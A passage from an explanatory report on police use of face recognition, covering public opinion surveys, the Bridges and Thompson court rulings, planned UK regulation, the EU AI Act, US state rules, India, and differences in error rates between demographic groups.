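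Anyone who objects to the cameras on privacy grounds has to take these arrests seriously, because suspects who remain free may harm someone else. But the cameras' benefit is only the arrests that would not have happened without them, and officers would have found some of the same people at home or during a traffic stop. Police do not publish an estimate of how many, so nobody can say how many faces they scan for each extra arrest.

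Face recognition also finds missing people. The Federation of American Scientists reports that police in New Delhi used it to identify almost 3,000 missing children, and that an American child-protection centre identifies child victims of sex trafficking with a tool that includes face recognition. In the Home Office survey, 65% of respondents thought that using live cameras to find vulnerable people was always or usually acceptable, compared with 59% for finding suspects.

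Face recognition can also save time for police and suspects. If a clear photograph leads detectives to the right person, they do not have to question everyone who fits a description. With a phone app, an officer may be able to confirm on the street that somebody is not the person police want. But when the picture is bad, a failure to match is a poor reason to rule anyone out, because a search with a fixed threshold can miss most of the people who are in the gallery.

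Some of these benefits do not require scanning crowds. Detectives can search with a picture of a suspect or a missing child, so someone can consistently support retrospective searches and oppose live scanning.

### What the public thinks

Overall, 64% of people in the Home Office survey supported police use of face recognition and 11% opposed it, but support depended on how the police used it.

| Use | Always acceptable | At least sometimes acceptable | Never acceptable |
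|---|---|---|---|
| Searching with a suspect's picture after a crime | 36% | 97% | 1% |
| Live cameras looking for vulnerable people | 31% | 91% | 5% |
| Live cameras looking for suspects | 24% | 88% | 8% |
| An officer's phone | 17% | 84% | 11% |

Acceptance of live cameras also varied by place, from 81% for airports and 61% for shopping centres and high streets to 38% for the areas around places of worship and 37% for residential streets. Support for face recognition was 81% among people who trusted the police completely and 30% among those who did not trust them at all. Black respondents were more likely than others to oppose it.

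Only 25% of respondents had heard a lot or a fair amount about police use of face recognition, and 34% had never heard of officers using it on their phones. Opinions could therefore change as more people encounter the cameras. Three-quarters thought the technology made it easier to catch criminals, but only 23% said it made them feel safer.

Public opinion was more mixed in 2026 surveys. Policing Insight (2026) reports a January survey of 1,001 people in England and Wales in which almost 80% were comfortable with police searching for people on watchlists, but only about 55% trusted the police to use the technology. In an Opinium poll reported by GB News in May, almost 60% saw live face recognition as a step towards a surveillance state, and more than three in five feared that it might wrongly implicate them. Liberty, the human rights organisation, reports that more than four in ten people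 want police to use the technology only once laws are in place.

Londoners, who have seen far more of the technology than most people in Britain, may be turning against the cameras. *Londoners increasingly sceptical of facial recognition technology* (Big Brother Watch, 2026) reports that scepticism rose by 8% in a year, and *'Orwellian mass surveillance'* (Jaffer, 2026) cites polling in which most Londoners raised concerns.

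These results are compatible, because a person can want police to catch a rapist, believe that cameras help, and still fear where the technology is heading. Majority support does not settle the argument, because rights to privacy and protest exist partly to protect people whom the majority would not protect.

### Ban, pause or regulate

Big Brother Watch wants Parliament to ban live face recognition or, failing that, to adopt limits at least as strict as the European Union's. Councils in Haringey, Newham, Islington and South Oxfordshire have passed symbolic motions for a ban. In 2019 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee called for police to temporarily stop using live face recognition. Liberty (2025) asked the government to halt the expansion of face recognition until it put safeguards in place.

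Others would let police keep using face recognition under a stricter law. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, says in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) that live face recognition conflicts directly with the rights to privacy, free expression and peaceful assembly. He still supports legislation that would allow proportionate use, with an oversight body that can inspect forces and make them comply. Gikay (2026), a law lecturer at Brunel University, proposes that someone outside the police authorise the deployments that need the closest scrutiny.

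The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism and State Threat Legislation, in *Response to Biometrics Consultation 2025/6* (2026), argues that the present law does not give police enough confidence to use the technology where they should, or assure the public that they are using it responsibly. Mahmood, Jones and Rowley want to expand the technology's use. Basu and Dal Babu, a former chief superintendent in the Met, support it with legal safeguards. After its consultation, the government concluded in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) that the public supports a specific law but disagrees about what it should contain.

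## What the law allows

POST notes that no Act deals specifically with face recognition or with how police should use it. Police in England and Wales rely on their common-law power to prevent and detect crime, and four statutes supply most of the rules. The Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 lets them photograph people they detain and use the pictures to investigate crime. The Data Protection Act 2018 lets them use face data to identify someone only where this is strictly necessary for law enforcement. The Human Rights Act 1998 requires any interference with private life to be proportionate and to have a basis in law. The Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to consider how their actions might affect people of different races, sexes and ages.

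A detective who wants to search the Police National Database needs a policing purpose and access to the system, but not a warrant or the approval of anyone outside the force. The law on what goes into the gallery is also loose. In 2012 the High Court ruled that the Metropolitan Police had breached the right to private life by keeping custody photographs of people who had not been convicted. The Home Office responded in 2017 by letting such people ask for deletion. Someone who does not know or think to ask can stay in the gallery for years, as Alvi Choudhury did.

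### The Bridges ruling

The leading British case concerns live cameras. South Wales Police scanned crowds in Cardiff, on a shopping street in December 2017 and at a protest outside an arms fair in March 2018. Ed Bridges, a civil-liberties campaigner, was present both times and went to court. He lost in 2019, but the Court of Appeal reversed the decision in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). Tomlinson (2020), in *Use of automatic facial recognition technology unlawful*, calls it the first successful legal challenge to the technology.

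Bridges won on three of his five grounds, as Deka Chambers' *Judgment in Bridges* (2020) explains. The most important was that the force's rules left individual officers too much discretion. Its watchlists could include anyone police wanted intelligence about, and nothing limited where the van could go. The interference with private life was therefore not "in accordance with the law". That standard requires rules that people can find, whose application they can roughly foresee, and that include safeguards against arbitrary decisions.

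The force had also written a defective data protection impact assessment, the document in which an organisation works out the risks of using personal data. The force had assumed that the cameras did not infringe anyone's right to private life, so it had not properly weighed the risks to people not on the watchlist.

Bridges's third successful ground was equality. The court found that the force had never tried to check whether the software was biased, either by testing it or by getting someone independent to do so. It did not find that the software was biased. The judges did not accept the supplier's secrecy about its training data as an excuse. They also rejected the argument that an officer's review of each match was enough, because people make mistakes in identifying faces too.

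Bridges lost on proportionality because the judges thought that the effect on him was negligible and that the benefits to the public could be large. He had argued that the court should also consider everyone else the cameras had scanned, but the judges replied that a very slight interference does not become more serious because it affects many people. On that reasoning, scanning 4.65 million faces is hardly more serious than scanning one. Critics of mass scanning see the harm in the scale itself, which a court cannot take into account if it weighs each scan alone.

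Neither side appealed further. The police force's barristers wrote in 5 Essex Chambers' *Court of Appeal gives important judgment concerning the use of facial recognition* that the judgment showed which changes would let the force carry on using face recognition. Police forces rewrote their policies and kept using the cameras.

### The challenge to the Met

Six years later, the High Court heard a challenge to the Met's rewritten policy. Shaun Thompson, a community worker, and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, brought the case after cameras near London Bridge wrongly flagged Thompson in February 2024. According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), the software had matched him to a photograph of his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. The large tests of lookalikes left out ordinary siblings, so this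 one case is useful evidence that siblings can cause false matches on the street.

On 21 April 2026, the judges Holgate and Farbey dismissed the claim in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*. The claimants argued that the Met's policy on live face recognition, like the one in *Bridges*, left too much to officers' discretion. They did not argue that the technology is unlawful in itself.

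The September 2024 policy allows police to use live cameras in three situations: at crime hotspots or places where people often go missing, to protect major events and important sites, and where intelligence suggests that a particular wanted person will be present. A senior officer must authorise each deployment and assess whether it is proportionate, including whether it might discourage lawful protest. The High Court concluded that these limits, together with detailed criteria for the watchlist, were clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions.

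The dispute centred on how hotspots were defined. Big Brother Watch says its expert evidence showed that the definition covers the vast majority of London, which would make the limit almost meaningless. The judges refused to admit the expert's reports because the reach of the cameras was not the issue before them. A power can be very broad and still lawful in this sense if clear rules govern its use. The judges also noted that some quiet areas qualify as hotspots and many busy ones do not.

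The ruling addresses whether the policy is clear enough, but not whether it permits too much scanning, because the claimants did not argue that it was disproportionate. They also brought no claim under the Equality Act and did not challenge the use of cameras at major events. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, thinks this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. The ruling also covers only live cameras, so it does not settle whether the rules for the Met's phone app are adequate.

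Thompson lost the case, but *Facial recognition fight*, by Big Brother Watch, reports that the Met paid him a settlement for the stop and rewrote its policy after the legal action began. The new policy no longer lets officers add people to a watchlist under the broad headings of victims, people at risk of harm or associates of wanted people. Big Brother Watch supports Thompson's attempt to appeal and is raising money for it. The April ruling stands unless a higher court overturns it.

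The European Court of Human Rights gave a stronger warning about protest in *Glukhin v Russia* (2023). Moscow police had identified a man from online pictures of his one-man protest on the underground, then apparently used live cameras to find and arrest him. A Russian court fined him for failing to give notice of the protest. The European court found breaches of his rights to privacy and free expression, and stressed that his protest had been peaceful. The Met's policy, by contrast, requires officers to consider the effect on protest, but those officers work for the force that wants to use the cameras.

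### Plans that are not yet law

On 4 November 2026 the Home Office announced an independent watchdog for England and Wales. It would check whether police forces comply with the rules and, in extreme cases, ask a court for an injunction to stop a force from using face recognition. Suppliers' software would have to pass independent tests for bias by age, sex and race. A statutory code would set standards for every force, and a separate code would cover shops and other businesses.

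The government also wants to restrict the technology to places where officers believe wanted people could be present. The effect would depend on the wording. The Met has about 17,000 people on its watchlists, so it could truthfully say that one of them might be on almost any busy street. The rule would limit police much more if it required a reason to expect a particular person. The Met's own policy requires this in only one of its three situations.

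None of these measures is in force. They depend on the Police Reform Bill, which the government had not laid before Parliament when the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner commented on 17 November. The commissioner welcomed the plans but asked what tests of necessity and proportionality the law would contain, who would decide whether a particular use is acceptable, and whether the watchdog would have enough money. The National Physical Laboratory judged the same software fair or unfair depending on the length of the watchlist, so the duty to test for bias means little until someone sets the threshold, the gallery and the size of the test.

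The Home Office intends the bill to give police specific powers to use the technology, as well as obligations, and to make it easier for forces to adopt new tools. According to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026), the framework would also cover other public bodies and some safeguarding work. In June, rights groups sent the Home Office a list of what they considered the minimum protections, as Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026) reports.

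The Home Affairs Committee opened a separate parliamentary inquiry on 25 November into whether new police technologies deliver what the government promised (*New inquiry*, 2026). The committee notes that attempts to modernise the Police National Database collapsed because they failed to meet standards for time, cost and quality.

Scotland already has some of what the bill would create. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner oversees a statutory code on biometric data, hears complaints from the public and has broad powers to investigate. In *New legal framework for biometrics and forensics*, the commissioner says the model has worked "exceptionally well" since 2021, though this is a self-assessment. Police Scotland does not use live face recognition, so the model has not been tested on the hardest case. O'Sullivan (2026) reports in *Scotland's biometrics commissioner renews call for legislation*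 that the commissioner, Brian Plastow, has again asked for a law on live use before police begin it.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has barred police since 2 February 2025 from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places unless they meet a series of conditions. "Remote" means identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance. This clearly covers scanning faces from a camera van, but less clearly covers photographing someone who poses for an officer's phone.

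An officer who wants to use live cameras must take these steps:

1. Check that national law allows it. The Act does not authorise police in any country to use live cameras by itself, and a country can keep a complete ban.
2. Have one of three purposes. These are finding particular missing people or victims of crimes such as trafficking; preventing a terrorist attack or a specific, imminent threat to life or safety; and finding a suspect in one of 16 kinds of serious crime, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.
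3. Target specific people, and limit the time and place.
4. Assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database.
5. Get approval from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency police can start first, but must apply within 24 hours. If the answer is no, they must stop and delete the data.

Police must also report each use to regulators, and cannot take a decision that harms someone legally on the basis of the output alone.

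A typical Met deployment would break these rules. Its watchlist covers thousands of people, including some who are wanted for offences outside the EU's list and some sex offenders whom police only want to check on. Police choose the location based on crime figures, and nobody outside the force approves the operation.

The rule for retrospective searches is much looser. Police need approval from a court or an administrative authority within 48 hours of starting, except when they use the software for the initial identification of a possible suspect from objective facts linked to the crime. This exception covers a detective trying to identify a burglar from CCTV. The Act forbids untargeted searches that have no link to a crime, a threat of crime or a missing person, and adverse decisions based only on the software's output. It generally requires two trained people to confirm a match separately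 before anyone acts on it, although national law can waive this for police.

The Act's duties for retrospective searches are among its rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those rules until December 2027 at the latest. During any postponement, national law and the EU's 2016 directive on police data would continue to govern these searches. The directive allows police to use biometric data only where strictly necessary, but does not prescribe checks on a match.

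National practice varies. French law has let police search a database of suspects' photographs since 2012, and France's highest administrative court upheld this in 2022. In October 2026, Crow's Nest relayed a report that French police were using footage from 80,000 cameras to identify rioters. Hungary went further in March 2025, when its parliament allowed police to use face recognition to identify people who attended banned events, including Pride marches. Attending was a minor offence, far less serious than those for which the EU allows live scanning. Critics argued that the law breached the AI Act, but a government could try to defend it by having police search the pictures afterwards. The difference between the rules for live and retrospective searches matters for protesters because police can film a march and search the faces the next day.

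### The United States

Congress has not passed a general law on police use of face recognition. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, but courts have long held that people have little expectation of privacy in what they show in public. The Supreme Court made an exception in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), requiring police to get a warrant for a week or more of a phone's past locations. Lawyers can argue that a network of face recognition cameras creates the same kind of record. Searching for a match to one CCTV image does not, so in most states a detective can do it without a judge's approval.

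Some states require more. Montana requires a warrant for most searches, and Massachusetts generally requires a court order, which is easier to get than a warrant. Maine restricts searches mainly to serious crimes, and officers must first have probable cause to believe the person in the picture committed one. Washington State allows live identification and continuing surveillance only with a warrant or in an emergency. In 2019, San Francisco became the first city to ban its own departments from using the technology, and other cities followed. In November 2026, Crow's Nest relayed a report that Shahana Hanif, a New York City councillor, had introduced a bill to ban biometric surveillance in public.

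A local rule can fail if nobody checks whether police follow it. In 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that New Orleans police had received live alerts from a privately run camera network for two years, although a city ordinance limited face recognition to searches for specific suspects in violent crimes.

In several states, including Washington, Maine and Maryland, a face recognition match cannot by itself give police probable cause, the level of suspicion they need for an arrest. Police can easily satisfy this rule with other evidence that relies on the same resemblance, such as the line-up in Robert Dillon's case. Detroit and Indiana have closed this gap. Virginia keeps the match out of the warrant application altogether, so police have to justify the arrest with their other evidence.

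Defendants can challenge a match only if they know about it. Willie Lynch asked a Florida court for the other candidates that the software had returned. In 2018 the appeal court rejected his claim because he could not show that their photographs looked like him, which was hard to do without seeing them. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeal court instead ordered prosecutors to give the defence information about the software and its error rates, the probe image and any changes to it, the ranked candidates and the analyst's qualifications. Washington and Maryland require disclosure by statute, but in many states it still depends on the judge.

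These state and city rules do not bind federal agents. Immigration officers use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people on the street and search government databases. According to an internal Department of Homeland Security document that the news site 404 Media published in 2025, people could not refuse a scan and the department would keep the pictures for 15 years, even those of citizens. Illinois and Chicago challenged the scans in January 2026 as part of a wider lawsuit over immigration enforcement. The same agent can choose whom to scan, interpret the match and detain the person without anyone else's approval.

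### India

India's Supreme Court recognised a constitutional right to privacy in 2017. Any interference with that right must have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim and be proportionate, much as in Europe. But India has no statute on police face recognition. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 lets the government exempt its own agencies from the rules, and a 2022 law on identifying suspects lets police collect photographs and iris scans and keep the records for 75 years.

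An officer in Delhi therefore faces few legal obstacles to a search. The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital-rights group, reported in 2022 that Delhi Police counted a match of 80% or more as positive. Like the 93% in Dillon's case, the 80% threshold means little without error rates for the software and gallery. The petition that India's Supreme Court took up in November 2026 could lead to the first national ruling on searches at protests, but so far the court has only asked the government to respond.

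### Error, unequal error and mass scanning

The table compares how these rules deal with wrong matches, differences between groups and the scanning of crowds.

| Jurisdiction | Error | Unequal error | Mass scanning |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales now | Police guidance treats a match as intelligence | Forces must look into possible bias | Forces need clear rules on whom to look for and where |
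| England and Wales, planned | Statutory code and watchdog | Independent tests for bias | Only where police believe wanted people could be |
| European Union | No adverse decision on the output alone; usually two reviewers | Suppliers of high-risk systems must check their data for bias | Ban with narrow exceptions |
| United States | Some states bar arrests on a match alone | Few states require tests | Warrants in some states, bans in some cities |
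| India | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule |

Rules about error mostly apply after the software has produced a name. They do little about the image being searched, although searching a blurred still with no threshold often leads to the wrong person. Adding a second reviewer helps less than expected because pairs that fool one person tend to fool others. Untrained volunteers accepted 21% of the most convincing false matches. Two such reviewers would both accept about 4% if their mistakes were independent, but the real figure would be higher, and could reach 21% if the second reviewer caught none of the first's mistakes.

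Police in Virginia can use only face recognition software that finds at least 98% of true matches in a NIST test, with minimal variation between demographic groups. Cognitec's software would look accurate and fair by that measure, since at a threshold of 0.8 it found about 99% of the right people in each main ethnic group in the British test. But at the same threshold, Black volunteers had more than 100 times as many false matches as White volunteers. A rule meant to protect innocent people has to limit false matches for each group, at the threshold and gallery size that police use.

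Regulators can also act against the company that supplies the gallery. Britain's data protection regulator fined Clearview AI £7.5 million in 2022 for collecting people's pictures from the internet, and ordered it to delete those of British residents. Clearview argues that its service does not monitor anyone's behaviour and that the order could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). In October 2026 the Court of Appeal heard the case, which turns on whether data protection law applies to a foreign company that supplies foreign police forces (Crane, 2026, *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope*). The AI Act bans companies from building face databases through untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV.

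The EU's rules require police to name a target and get approval from a court or an independent authority before they switch on the cameras, however accurate their software is. Police in England and Wales must follow a published policy that they write and can change themselves.
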